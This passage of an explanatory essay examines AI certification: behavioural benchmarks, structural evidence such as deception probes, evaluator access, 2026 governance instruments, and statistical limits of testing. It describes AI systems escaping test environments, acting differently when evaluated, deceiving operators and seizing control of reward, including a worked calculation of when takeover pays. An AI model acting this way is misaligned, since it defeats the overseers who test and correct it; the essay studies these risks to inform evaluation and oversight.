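# Behavioural benchmarks and structural reporting in the certification of AI models

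## What is being certified, and with what kinds of evidence

Certification of an AI model is a formal statement by a responsible body that the model, or a system built on it, meets stated requirements for a stated use. Most of the evidence for such statements comes from behavioural tests, in which an evaluator gives the system tasks and scores its answers. Some researchers and policy groups want certifying bodies to consider structural reporting as well, which is the disclosure of how a model is built and what happens inside it while it runs. How much this could add depends on what a certificate is meant to establish, and current AI certificates establish different things.

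### Certification, evaluation and audit

The vocabulary comes from ordinary product regulation. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not certify anything itself. Testing is narrower than certification and determines one or more characteristics of an object. A laboratory that measures the cholesterol in a blood sample has tested the sample, but somebody else must decide what level is acceptable.

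ISO/IEC 17000:2020, the formal standard behind these terms, defines an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements, as quoted in Gaia-X's *Attestation*. According to a note to that definition, the statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. If a producer makes the statement about its own product, the standard calls it a declaration. Certification is attestation by a third party, according to Gaia-X's *Certification*.

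An evaluation can be excellent without certifying anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and "verification" only for confirming that a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who may check both the claims and the organisation's compliance with a standard. "Assurance" is wider than any of these terms. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* uses it for the whole process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a process or an organisation.

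Evaluators of the most capable models often work without agreed requirements, even about their own working conditions. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed that it had. Its findings may still be sound, but a certifying body would have needed a rule for deciding whether four days' evidence was enough.

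### What certificates cover today

One well-known AI certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's AI management system rather than a model. This system consists of the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which the organisation develops or uses AI. The approach follows an old pattern, as IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) notes that people associate certification mostly with management standards such as ISO 9001. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that a company may certify a single department, and that no widely adopted standard yet deals fully with changes in a model's performance after retraining. Two developers can therefore hold the same certificate even if one sells a much less reliable model.

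The British Standards Institution (BSI), which certifies organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, announced three more schemes in October 2026 that focus more closely on the product. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes them alongside the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
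| Conformity assessment for high-risk biometric systems | Technical documentation, the quality management system and, where applicable, model capabilities and datasets | For now, preparation for the assessment that the EU AI Act requires |
| Performance assessment for large language models | Outputs of a finished application: correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity, quality of summaries | An independent evaluation, with strengths and areas for improvement |
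| Risk management assessment | How well the developer identifies, controls and manages the risks of one product | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | A certificate for the organisation |

BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* advertises accredited certification for the biometric scheme, and BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council in March. Accreditation is a judgement that a body is competent to assess, but BSI must also become a notified body before it can issue the certificates that the Act prescribes. Biometric Update reports that the service is a pilot until then.

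The language-model scheme offers testing rather than certification as defined above. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes it as a technical testing service that measures an organisation's own implementation against defined criteria. The risk scheme is therefore the only one of the three that now yields a certificate. BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* can cover a "product, model, module or system", so in principle a bare model could be certified. The certificate would attest that the model's risks are soundly managed, judged by two published frameworks (the US NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894), but would not attest a measured level of safety.

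A company can hold several of these at once. Corsight, which makes facial-recognition software, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management system and a BSI performance mark for its technology, which it earned after tests on controlled datasets, checks for bias and trials with degraded images (Biometric Update, *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*). A buyer could not learn the software's error rates from the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone.

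Germany's TÜV inspection bodies plan to offer a choice of three AI certifications in a joint programme from 2027. According to mobiFlip's *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, one of them adds tests of selected properties, such as how well a system copes with unexpected input. Joachim Bühler, who heads the TÜV association, says in ap Verlag's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* that a buyer needs to know which use the inspectors tested a system for and which risks the test covered. International guidance on designing such schemes, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), is still a draft and was open for comment until 3 November 2026.

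The inspectors in all these programmes read documents, interview people or test outputs. Neither BSI nor the TÜV bodies advertise any measurement of a model's internal activity.

### Inside a language model

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers in a fixed pattern and passes the results to the next layer. The model then turns the final results back into text.

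The multipliers are the **weights**. Training sets them through a very long series of small adjustments, and afterwards they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. A model's file is little more than a list of its weights, which may number in the hundreds of billions. **Activations** are the intermediate numbers that the layers produce while the model processes a particular text, and they change whenever the text does. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

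Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the **chain of thought**, before they answer. Each token of this text becomes input for the next step, so a reader can follow some of the model's work. The text doesn't show the arithmetic that produces each token, and it is not guaranteed to describe that arithmetic faithfully.

### Behavioural and structural evidence

A **behavioural benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the model's outputs. One example is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons, version 1.0 covers twelve categories of hazard with over 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private so that developers cannot train on them. The safety rating depends on the percentage of prompts that the system handles inappropriately. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists three limits.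 The prompts were written for the test rather than collected from real malicious or vulnerable users, the test includes no sustained interactions, and it gives no credit for usefulness, so a system that refused everything could in principle pass.

An **architecture-level metric** is a number computed from a model's design, training recipe or configuration, without prompting the model. The usual example is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Brundage and colleagues mention a training-compute figure as the kind of property that an outside party could confirm or refute. It measures the size of the training effort, and linking it to danger or reliability requires a separate argument.

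An **internal-state metric** is a number computed from a model's activations or weights. One example is the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. To build a probe for deception, an evaluator collects answers that she can label honest or deceptive and records the activations *a* at one layer while the model produces each answer. She then fits a list of coefficients *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·a + b* is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones, and tests the probe on answers she held back. The result is often summarised as the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite another group's probes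 with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on realistic concealment scenarios. These values are high, but they apply to particular probes and scenarios and don't measure a model's honesty in general.

Structural reporting covers both training-compute figures and probe results, which have little in common except that neither is a model output. Behavioural work is much more familiar. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for validating AI agents, assigns 105 of 262 papers to behavioural validation, its largest category. It finds that most of this work scores task success or rates the process in broad terms.

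### What an evaluator may see

An evaluator's access to the model determines which of these kinds of evidence it can produce. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines the usual terms, black-box, grey-box and white-box, for tests of dangerous capabilities. With **black-box** access, the evaluator sends inputs and observes outputs. **Grey-box** access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens or a portion of the activations, and may include permission to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. **White-box** access provides the weights, the full activations and the gradients, which measure how the output would change with a slight change to each weight. A probe does not strictly require white-box access, since a developer could run the evaluator's prompts and share the activations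 from one layer without sharing the weights.

Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, data, deployment details and the developer's internal findings. Seth and Sankarapu rank this above black-box and below grey-box on a single scale. The ranking is convenient but can mislead. An evaluator who has the weights can count them and the layers, but cannot tell from them how many operations the training took. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that white-box access typically doesn't extend to the training data either. The evidence for a training-compute figure is in the developer's records, and access to activations cannot replace them.

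The same paper defends black-box access, with good reason, as the minimum that any audit should have. Outputs are concrete evidence about the system under audit, the method works whatever the system's design, and auditors can query the system repeatedly. However, the paper goes too far in claiming that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to behaviour in practice. They can be only if the system under test has the same configuration, and receives the same sort of inputs, as the one in use. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes one complication, which is that guardrails on a released product can hide what the underlying model can do. It adds that reading the chain of thought can help an evaluator tell a refusal from an inability.

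### One set of weights, three deployments

A **deployment** is a model together with its prompts, tools, memory, safeguards, numerical precision and users. Suppose a developer trains one model and releases it in three deployments.

- **Deployment A** is a chat service on the developer's own servers. A filter screens each question before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user.
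- **Deployment B** is an agent. Other software lets the same weights drive a web browser, run code and send messages, and stores notes that the agent can consult weeks later.
- **Deployment C** is a numerically compressed copy on a customer's own machines. Compression here means rounding each weight so that it takes less storage: 70 billion weights at 16 bits each fill 140 gigabytes, and at 4 bits each about 35. The developer's filter does not come with the copy, and the developer cannot watch how the customer uses it.

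Deployment C has only a near copy of the weights, because rounding changes almost all of them slightly. Whether these changes matter needs to be measured.

Existing schemes would treat the three deployments unevenly. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the developer would be the same for all three. BSI's test of language-model applications suits deployment A well, but the result would apply to the model and filter together, and the customer who runs deployment C has only the model. AILuminate's graders face the same difficulty, so MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists bare models and assembled systems separately. A benchmark without sustained interactions would leave most of deployment B untested. For agents, BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists a separate certification, AIUC, which involves an audit and tests of safety, security, reliability and operational controls.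 Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance to the result.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), who advocate certification, complain in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that evaluators almost everywhere examine the model and its outputs, although trust depends on who uses the system, for what and under what oversight. The BSI scheme for finished applications is an exception, but deployments A, B and C support the main complaint. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the corresponding mistake of drawing a conclusion about the whole from an examination of one part. They propose auditing the developer's whole organisation, including its computing hardware and governance, and not only single models or systems. Because AI systems keep changing after an audit,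 they want each finding to include explicit assumptions and to lapse when a key assumption no longer holds. A new filter might be enough to make a finding about deployment A lapse.

Structural evidence looks attractive here because some of it stays the same across deployments. The compute used in the original training, for example, is the same for all three. A probe result is less likely to carry over, because the agent's long notes and tool outputs produce different activations from those of a short chat, and rounding the weights changes the activations too. Some legal duties also apply to a model and others to the system that contains it. Equal scores for two deployments justify equal conclusions only under certain conditions, which someone has to check. Given these limits, what could a responsible body truthfully state in one certificate about deployments A, B and C?

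## What governance proposals require on extreme and long-horizon risk

A truthful certificate is hardest to write for harms that are very large or slow to develop. Testers can count a model's factual errors, but they cannot wait for a catastrophe to measure its risk, and a test that lasts an afternoon reveals little about an agent that works for months. Some researchers want developers to test for these dangers and act on the results. Others think certain agents could never be tested safely and that nobody should build them. Under the laws and pledges of 2026, developers are mostly expected to assess the risks and report their findings.

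### Capability and alignment evaluations

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out a detailed plan for testing. It defines a risk as extreme if the harm would be very large, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or would badly disrupt the social and political order, as a war between states would.

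The plan divides the tests into two kinds. A **dangerous-capability evaluation** measures whether a model can do things that would help to cause extreme harm. An **alignment evaluation** measures whether the model has a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully. The plan lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition, self-proliferation and long-horizon planning. Self-proliferation means escaping from the local environment, earning money and running further AI systems. A model is capable of long-horizon planning if it can make plans with many interdependent steps, adapt them to unexpected obstacles or adversaries, and do so in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error.

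Planning is useful for ordinary work, so treating every model that can plan as dangerous would flag many harmless products. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to involve several capabilities in combination. They propose that a developer treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Before releasing such a model, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment.

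The rule relies mostly on alignment evaluations, which the authors expect to be harder to build. They mention a language agent that claims not to object to being shut down. The agent gives up nothing by saying this, so the claim is poor evidence of what it would do if it could actually prevent the shutdown. They recommend testing across many settings, designing some of them to tempt the model, and studying how behaviour carries over from one setting to another.

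Evaluation results should then enter four kinds of decision:

1. **Training.** Before a large training run, the developer tests weaker models and tries to forecast what the new one will do. Alarming results justify delaying the run, pausing it, changing the method or training a smaller model. In a mature regime, an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve a risky run.
2. **Deployment.** The results help to determine whether to release the model, and with what safeguards. Standards or regulation could set a minimum time for testing before release, a rule that would have helped SecureBio when it got four days with Astra. Testing continues after release, because users find new applications and the developer may connect new tools.
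3. **Transparency.** The developer reports alarming results to other developers, auditors or regulators, and shares its risk assessment before release.
4. **Security.** The more dangerous the model, the more tightly the developer guards it against thieves, its own staff and the model itself.

This plan already includes structural evidence. Shevlane and colleagues say that a set of evaluations should ideally be both "behavioural and mechanistic", and should eventually examine how a model produces its behaviour. They hope to study how a model represents its goals internally and to detect when its outputs misreport what it knows. Their reason, which applies directly to certification, is that a model able to recognise a test could behave well because it is being tested. But they name no internal metric or threshold, and all four decisions can be made without one. In 2023 this was a research aim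 that a certifying body could not have used as a requirement.

### Agents that nobody could safely test

A developer who follows this plan builds a model first and then finds out whether it is dangerous. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, reject that sequence for what they call long-term planning agents. Their concern is with agents that plan over a long time horizon far more effectively than people do. The argument, published in *Science*, begins with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. It has four premises:

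1. The agent's objective is to maximise its reward.
2. People can withhold the reward at some point.
3. An advanced agent therefore has a strong incentive to take people out of the loop if it gets the opportunity. Long-term planning agents with other objectives have a similar incentive to deceive people and thwart their control.
4. Empirical testing of sufficiently capable agents is unlikely to uncover this tendency.

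A longer time horizon can give an agent more reason to seize control of its reward. Suppose an agent can earn one unit of reward a day for *T* days, and expects a 10 per cent chance that its operators will withhold the second half. If it leaves them in control, it can expect 0.9*T* + 0.1(*T*/2) = 0.95*T*. If it gives up five units to seize control of the reward, it gets *T* − 5, which is more only if *T* is greater than 100. By seizing control, an agent that plans ten days ahead would get 5 units instead of an expected 9.5, while one that plans a thousand days ahead would get 995 instead of 950.

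If a failed attempt leads to permanent shutdown and no reward, the thousand-day agent should make the attempt only if its chance of success exceeds 950/995, or about 95.5 per cent. The chance is far lower inside a sealed test environment, so the agent would cooperate in every such test, however many the evaluator ran. Its good behaviour would show only that it did not expect to succeed there, and it might still act differently once it had wide access to the internet.

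Evaluators want to know whether a system would try to bypass human control. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) argues that testing for this is dangerous if the system gets a realistic opportunity to do so, and uninformative if the opportunity is unrealistic.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators should forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also want mandatory reporting and controls on production. A certifying body's only role in such a regime would be to confirm that a developer had not built a forbidden agent.

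The main objection to the ban concerns enforcement. If tests cannot show whether an agent is too dangerous, a regulator must identify it before it is built, and "sufficiently capable" does not set a measurable threshold. Controls on resources are a weak substitute. *Position* (2025), which proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, argues that rules based on the scale of computation miss capability that comes from computation at the time of use. The paper does not discuss the ban, but its argument applies to any version that relies on training compute. Such a ban could forbid a large, harmless model while permitting a smaller one that becomes a formidable planner when given more time to work.

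The first premise is also open to doubt. Training with rewards changes a system's weights so that it takes rewarded actions more often, but the trained system need not want reward. The argument is strong for an agent that explicitly plans to maximise a future reward signal. Somebody would have to show that the premise holds for a language model that learned mostly from text, with some reinforcement learning afterwards.

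*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that in July 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident supports the claim that tests of agents can be unsafe. It also counts somewhat against the claim that tests reveal nothing, since OpenAI and the public learned of this behaviour because it happened during a test. Cohen and colleagues could reply that they have in mind far better planners than these agents, which might have noticed that a conspicuous attack was a mistake.

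### What the instruments of 2026 ask for

No instrument in force includes the ban. The main instruments differ in legal force and in how much they require a developer to show.

| Instrument | Force in December 2026 | What the developer does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluates the model, including by adversarial testing; assesses and mitigates systemic risks; reports serious incidents; secures the model | Test results and documentation |
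| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary means of demonstrating compliance with the Act | Manages four named systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout the model's life | Test results and documentation |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Reports its assessment of catastrophic risks; reports critical safety incidents within 15 days | The developer's own reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, with effect from 1 January 2027 | Publishes its safety plans; reports safety incidents within 72 hours | The developer's own reports |
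| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Gives the US government early access to certain models | Classified tests of cyber capabilities |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary pledge by six technology companies | Maintains internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Internal and external review |

The European rules go furthest into long-horizon risk. The Code of Practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. It lists misalignment, self-replication, deception and resistance to goal changes among the possible causes. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control more narrowly, as AI systems operating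 outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The Code's definition is more useful to an evaluator because a test can show part of the problem, such as a model obstructing a shutdown command, while nobody could safely stage the situation the International AI Safety Report describes.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Code divides the sources of risk into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (what it is likely to do) and affordances (what its surroundings allow or encourage). This is close to Shevlane and colleagues' scheme, with the deployment added. Deployments A, B and C have roughly the same capabilities but very different affordances, because only the agent in deployment B has a browser, code execution and lasting memory. A developer who follows the Code therefore cannot determine the risk of deployment B by testing the chat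 service in deployment A.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk, but it does not prescribe a test that a model must pass. It refers to standardised protocols and the state of the art, so what it requires in practice will change as evaluators improve their methods. The Act classifies models as posing systemic risk largely by their training compute, an architecture-level metric. Providers of those models then meet the duty through evaluations and documents.

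California's SB 53 relies more heavily on disclosure. According to Seth and Sankarapu, it accepts self-attested transparency reports from developers, along with incident disclosures, and requires no third-party audit before launch. Goyal and colleagues report that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting, because the Act defines critical safety incidents around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. This definition leaves out escapes from tests, which are the failure that Cohen and colleagues feared and some of the best early evidence on long-horizon risk.

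According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation of the breach, over six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. These conditions would make it difficult to certify anything about the model, even if every finding in the report were correct.

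New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 in requiring published safety plans, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It is not binding until January. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill in Congress, so a certifying body cannot treat its provisions as requirements. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposed federal legislation would require audits of frontier AI companies.

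Executive Order 14409 gives the US government a direct role in testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the procedure. National security agencies build a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure firms.

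The same article criticises the order because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors, and that the US standards institute, NIST, publish criteria for trusted partners. The order covers only cyber capability. This capability contributes to loss of control, but a cyber benchmark does not measure whether a model resists shutdown or pursues its own long-term goals. Because the threshold is secret, a buyer could not learn from the designation what the government had established about deployment C.

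The White House accord covers more companies' internal controls than any test programme could, but it is not legally enforceable. An external audit against a published standard could make the accord more valuable. Writing such a standard would be difficult, whichever of these instruments it was for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview of American plans for independent assessment, calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

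### How far the required evidence is from what verifiers can obtain

Seth and Sankarapu tried to measure this difficulty across 21 instruments in May 2026. They define the **audit gap** for an instrument *i* as the distance between *Aᵢ*, the level of access that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes, and *Vᵢ*, the level that independent verifiers can currently obtain. Both levels lie on a single scale that runs from behavioural (black-box) access to state-embedded access, one step above white-box, in which a government body uses statutory powers to inspect the developer. The steps have an order but no fixed size, so averaging the gaps would make no sense.

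The authors then give each instrument a colour:

- **Green** means that *Vᵢ* is at least as high as *Aᵢ*, so verification is feasible now.
- **Amber** means that *Vᵢ* is lower, but that controlled access under contracts and in secure facilities could close the gap.
- **Red** means that *Vᵢ* is lower and that independent verifiers do not use the necessary access at scale.

To assign *Aᵢ*, they record what the instrument explicitly requires, the technical assumption behind that requirement, the evidence the instrument accepts and the access this evidence depends on. They always set *Vᵢ* to the highest level routinely available to four evaluation bodies (the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements.

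Their full table has sixteen amber rows and three red ones. The red rows are the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems, SB 53, and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. The accompanying text gives the number of red rows as four because it counts SB 1047 twice. A United Nations resolution has no colour. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a governance questionnaire, is part green and part amber, the best result in the table. It is part green because most of its claims concern things like bias metrics and robustness to specified inputs, which an outsider can check by rerunning the tests.

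In the paper's coding, no instrument is rated green for all its claims. SB 1047, which was vetoed, is the only one whose accepted evidence would have required white-box access. For the other instruments in the sample, legislators have asked for safety from extreme risks without asking for full access to the models.

The inventory is a useful overview, but its colours deserve less trust than the general argument. The paper checks only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal texts: Article 55, SB 53, AI Verify and China's interim measures on generative AI. It relies on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. The paper also acknowledges that the coding is partly normative, since *Vᵢ* depends on a judgement about what an outside verifier should ordinarily be able to obtain. Recoding five of the most contestable amber rows did not change the overall finding.

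The definition has a more serious problem, which that check does not address. Article 55 and SB 53 have the same access codes, behavioural plus outside-the-box, but Article 55 is amber and SB 53 is red. Seth and Sankarapu say that tests and documents cannot verify the catastrophic-risk claims in SB 53. This may well be true, but the audit gap as they define it compares levels of access and does not measure whether the evidence is good enough for the claim. If a law accepts a developer's documents and a verifier can read them, the gap is zero even if the documents prove very little. The United Arab Emirates' strategy is amber even though the table gives it no access code.

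The claims also depend on interpretation. By the paper's own account, SB 53 explicitly requires a report on how the developer assessed catastrophic risks. The paper infers that this report can be meaningful only if the developer can establish that its model lacks hidden objectives or precursors of loss of control. A regulator could reasonably disagree and say that the law requires an honest account of what the developer did, including what it could not find out. The paper concedes that the gap may be partly deliberate, because regulators in other fields often require documented risk management when they cannot verify the outcome.

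The dispute affects what certificates can claim. An auditor with the documents can check the statement "The developer assessed loss-of-control risk by these methods and reported these results." But the statement "The model has no hidden objective" is an **absence claim**, a claim that the model lacks some property, and the reports required by SB 53 would not be enough to support it. Seth and Sankarapu want legal texts to separate these two kinds of claim, and that recommendation doesn't depend on the colour of any row. They would also add structural evidence to voluntary testing before release, starting with a pilot.

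### What common benchmarks cover

Even a modest report on loss of control needs tests that address it. Prandi and colleagues examined whether common benchmarks supply such tests by classifying 194,955 benchmark questions according to the capabilities and propensities in the EU Code. None of the questions addressed evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research and development.

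They searched the public documents of five large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google) for benchmarks and chose five that seemed relevant to the Code. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, because it was newer and written by experts. They then compared three language models' labels with those of human annotators on a sample of 597 questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the annotators at a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Gemini then classified the whole collection, and could assign a question to several categories.

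| Category in the EU Code | Questions found |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Power-seeking and similar goal pursuit | 15 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| AI research and development | 0 |

The larger numbers need careful interpretation. MMLU, a set of exam questions, supplies most of the hallucination total because any wrong answer to a factual question is counted as a hallucination. The combined estimate for loss of control is 844 relevant questions, or 0.4 per cent of the full collection. But 813 of these are about misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer them all correctly and still deceive its operators. Only 31 questions cover other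 aspects of loss of control. The 851 questions on long-horizon planning are also less relevant than they appear, because each has an expected answer and none requires an agent to pursue a task over days.

The zeros are believable, and a moderate error rate in the classification would not change the overall result. They are also unsurprising, because all six benchmarks consist of questions and answers, and it is difficult to see how an exam question could reveal whether a model would evade oversight. The study excluded coding benchmarks as insufficiently relevant to safety, although some of them are closer to AI research than any of the six it included. It therefore supports only the conclusion that a developer could not demonstrate compliance with the Code through these six benchmarks alone.

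Later writers have overstated the result. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, repeats it as a finding about "the entire public benchmark corpus", although the original covers six benchmarks and says it does not exhaust the field. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, but object that these are often confidential and do not belong to any standardised public framework. This is a fair complaint about what outsiders can inspect and compare, but such tests do take place. Shevlane and colleagues reported in 2023 that ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

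## What passing a behavioural test can and cannot establish

Suppose evaluators had good tests for loss of control and the agent in deployment B passed all of them. A certifying body would still need a reason to expect the same behaviour in use. Liu argues in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* that the test record alone cannot provide this reason, even if the evaluator makes no statistical mistake.

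### Two policies with the same record

In this argument a *history* is everything an agent has read and done up to a given moment, including its notes. A *policy* is the rule that determines how likely the agent is to take each possible action after each history. The certifying body wants to know whether the policy's risk in deployment is at most some limit *r*. The argument runs as follows:

1. A fixed test procedure can produce only some histories, and the evaluator sees transcripts of those alone.
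2. Deployment also produces histories that the procedure cannot. The safety claim depends on what the agent does in some of these, the "bad set".
3. The policies that the agent might have include some that differ only on histories outside the tests.
4. An unsafe policy can therefore copy a safe one on every history that the evaluator can reach, and fail on the bad set.
5. The two policies then produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities, so the record fits both equally well.

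Suppose every test of deployment B lasts a day, but customers run the agent for months. A safe policy always asks before deleting files. An unsafe policy also asks until the agent's notes are more than 30 days old, then deletes files without asking. If this happens in 2 per cent of customers' runs, the unsafe policy far exceeds a limit of 0.1 per cent, but no one-day test can detect it.

More sophisticated analysis of the transcripts would not help. Let *a* be the probability that the evaluator's rule certifies an agent with transcripts like these. The rule wrongly certifies the unsafe agent with probability *a* and wrongly rejects the safe one with probability 1 − *a*. These error rates add up to 1 under any rule, just as they would if the evaluator decided by tossing a coin. Running a million more one-day tests would not change the sum.

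Liu's argument doesn't make the unsafe policy likely, but it means that something other than the transcripts has to exclude it. Lift inspectors also rely on knowledge from outside the test. A lift that has passed its inspection could in principle drop on its ten-thousandth trip, but inspectors can certify it because they already know a good deal about cables and brakes, which rules out most of the strange ways a lift could behave. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *the limits of black box evaluations two hypotheticals*, similarly argues that readers who are sure a far-fetched example does not apply to current models should ask themselves how they know.

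The premise that such policies are possible holds for language models. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, built one by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with ordinary supervised learning. The model complied perfectly when the context openly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the context only implied one. Because this divergence was trained deliberately, the experiment does not show how often such policies arise by accident.

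Santos-Grueiro also distinguishes two reasons why a model might behave better in tests. It may be fragile, having learned good behaviour only for prompts that look like test prompts, or it may behave well strategically. The two look the same in the tests, and either would make the certificate wrong.

### The cost of ruling out a rare failure

Sometimes the tests can reach the bad set but seldom do. Liu shows that if each run reaches it with probability ε, an evaluator needs on the order of 1/ε runs for a fixed chance of detecting the problem. One run misses it with probability 1 − ε, so *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−*n*ε). To keep the chance of missing it below η, ln(1/η)/ε runs are enough. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates the number of queries for ε = 0.001. The first hit takes 1,000 queries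 on average, while 2,996 queries give a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit and 4,606 give a 99 per cent chance.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test records no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Since ln 20 is very close to 3, the bound is about 3/*n*. If an agent works for eight hours on each task, the testing time needed to lower the bound rises quickly.

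| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed | Agent-hours at 8 hours a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 240,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 24,000,000 |

Ten thousand copies of the agent, working day and night, would take 100 days to complete the runs in the last row. A single failure during the test would raise the number of runs required to about 4.7 million. Even if every run passed, a service that handles ten million runs a day could still have ten failures daily.

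The bound also holds only under several assumptions:

- **The runs are independent.** An evaluator who repeats 1,000 scenarios 3,000 times each has three million runs. But if the danger lies in the choice of scenario, the evidence is closer to 1,000 runs, and the bound is 0.3 per cent rather than one in a million.
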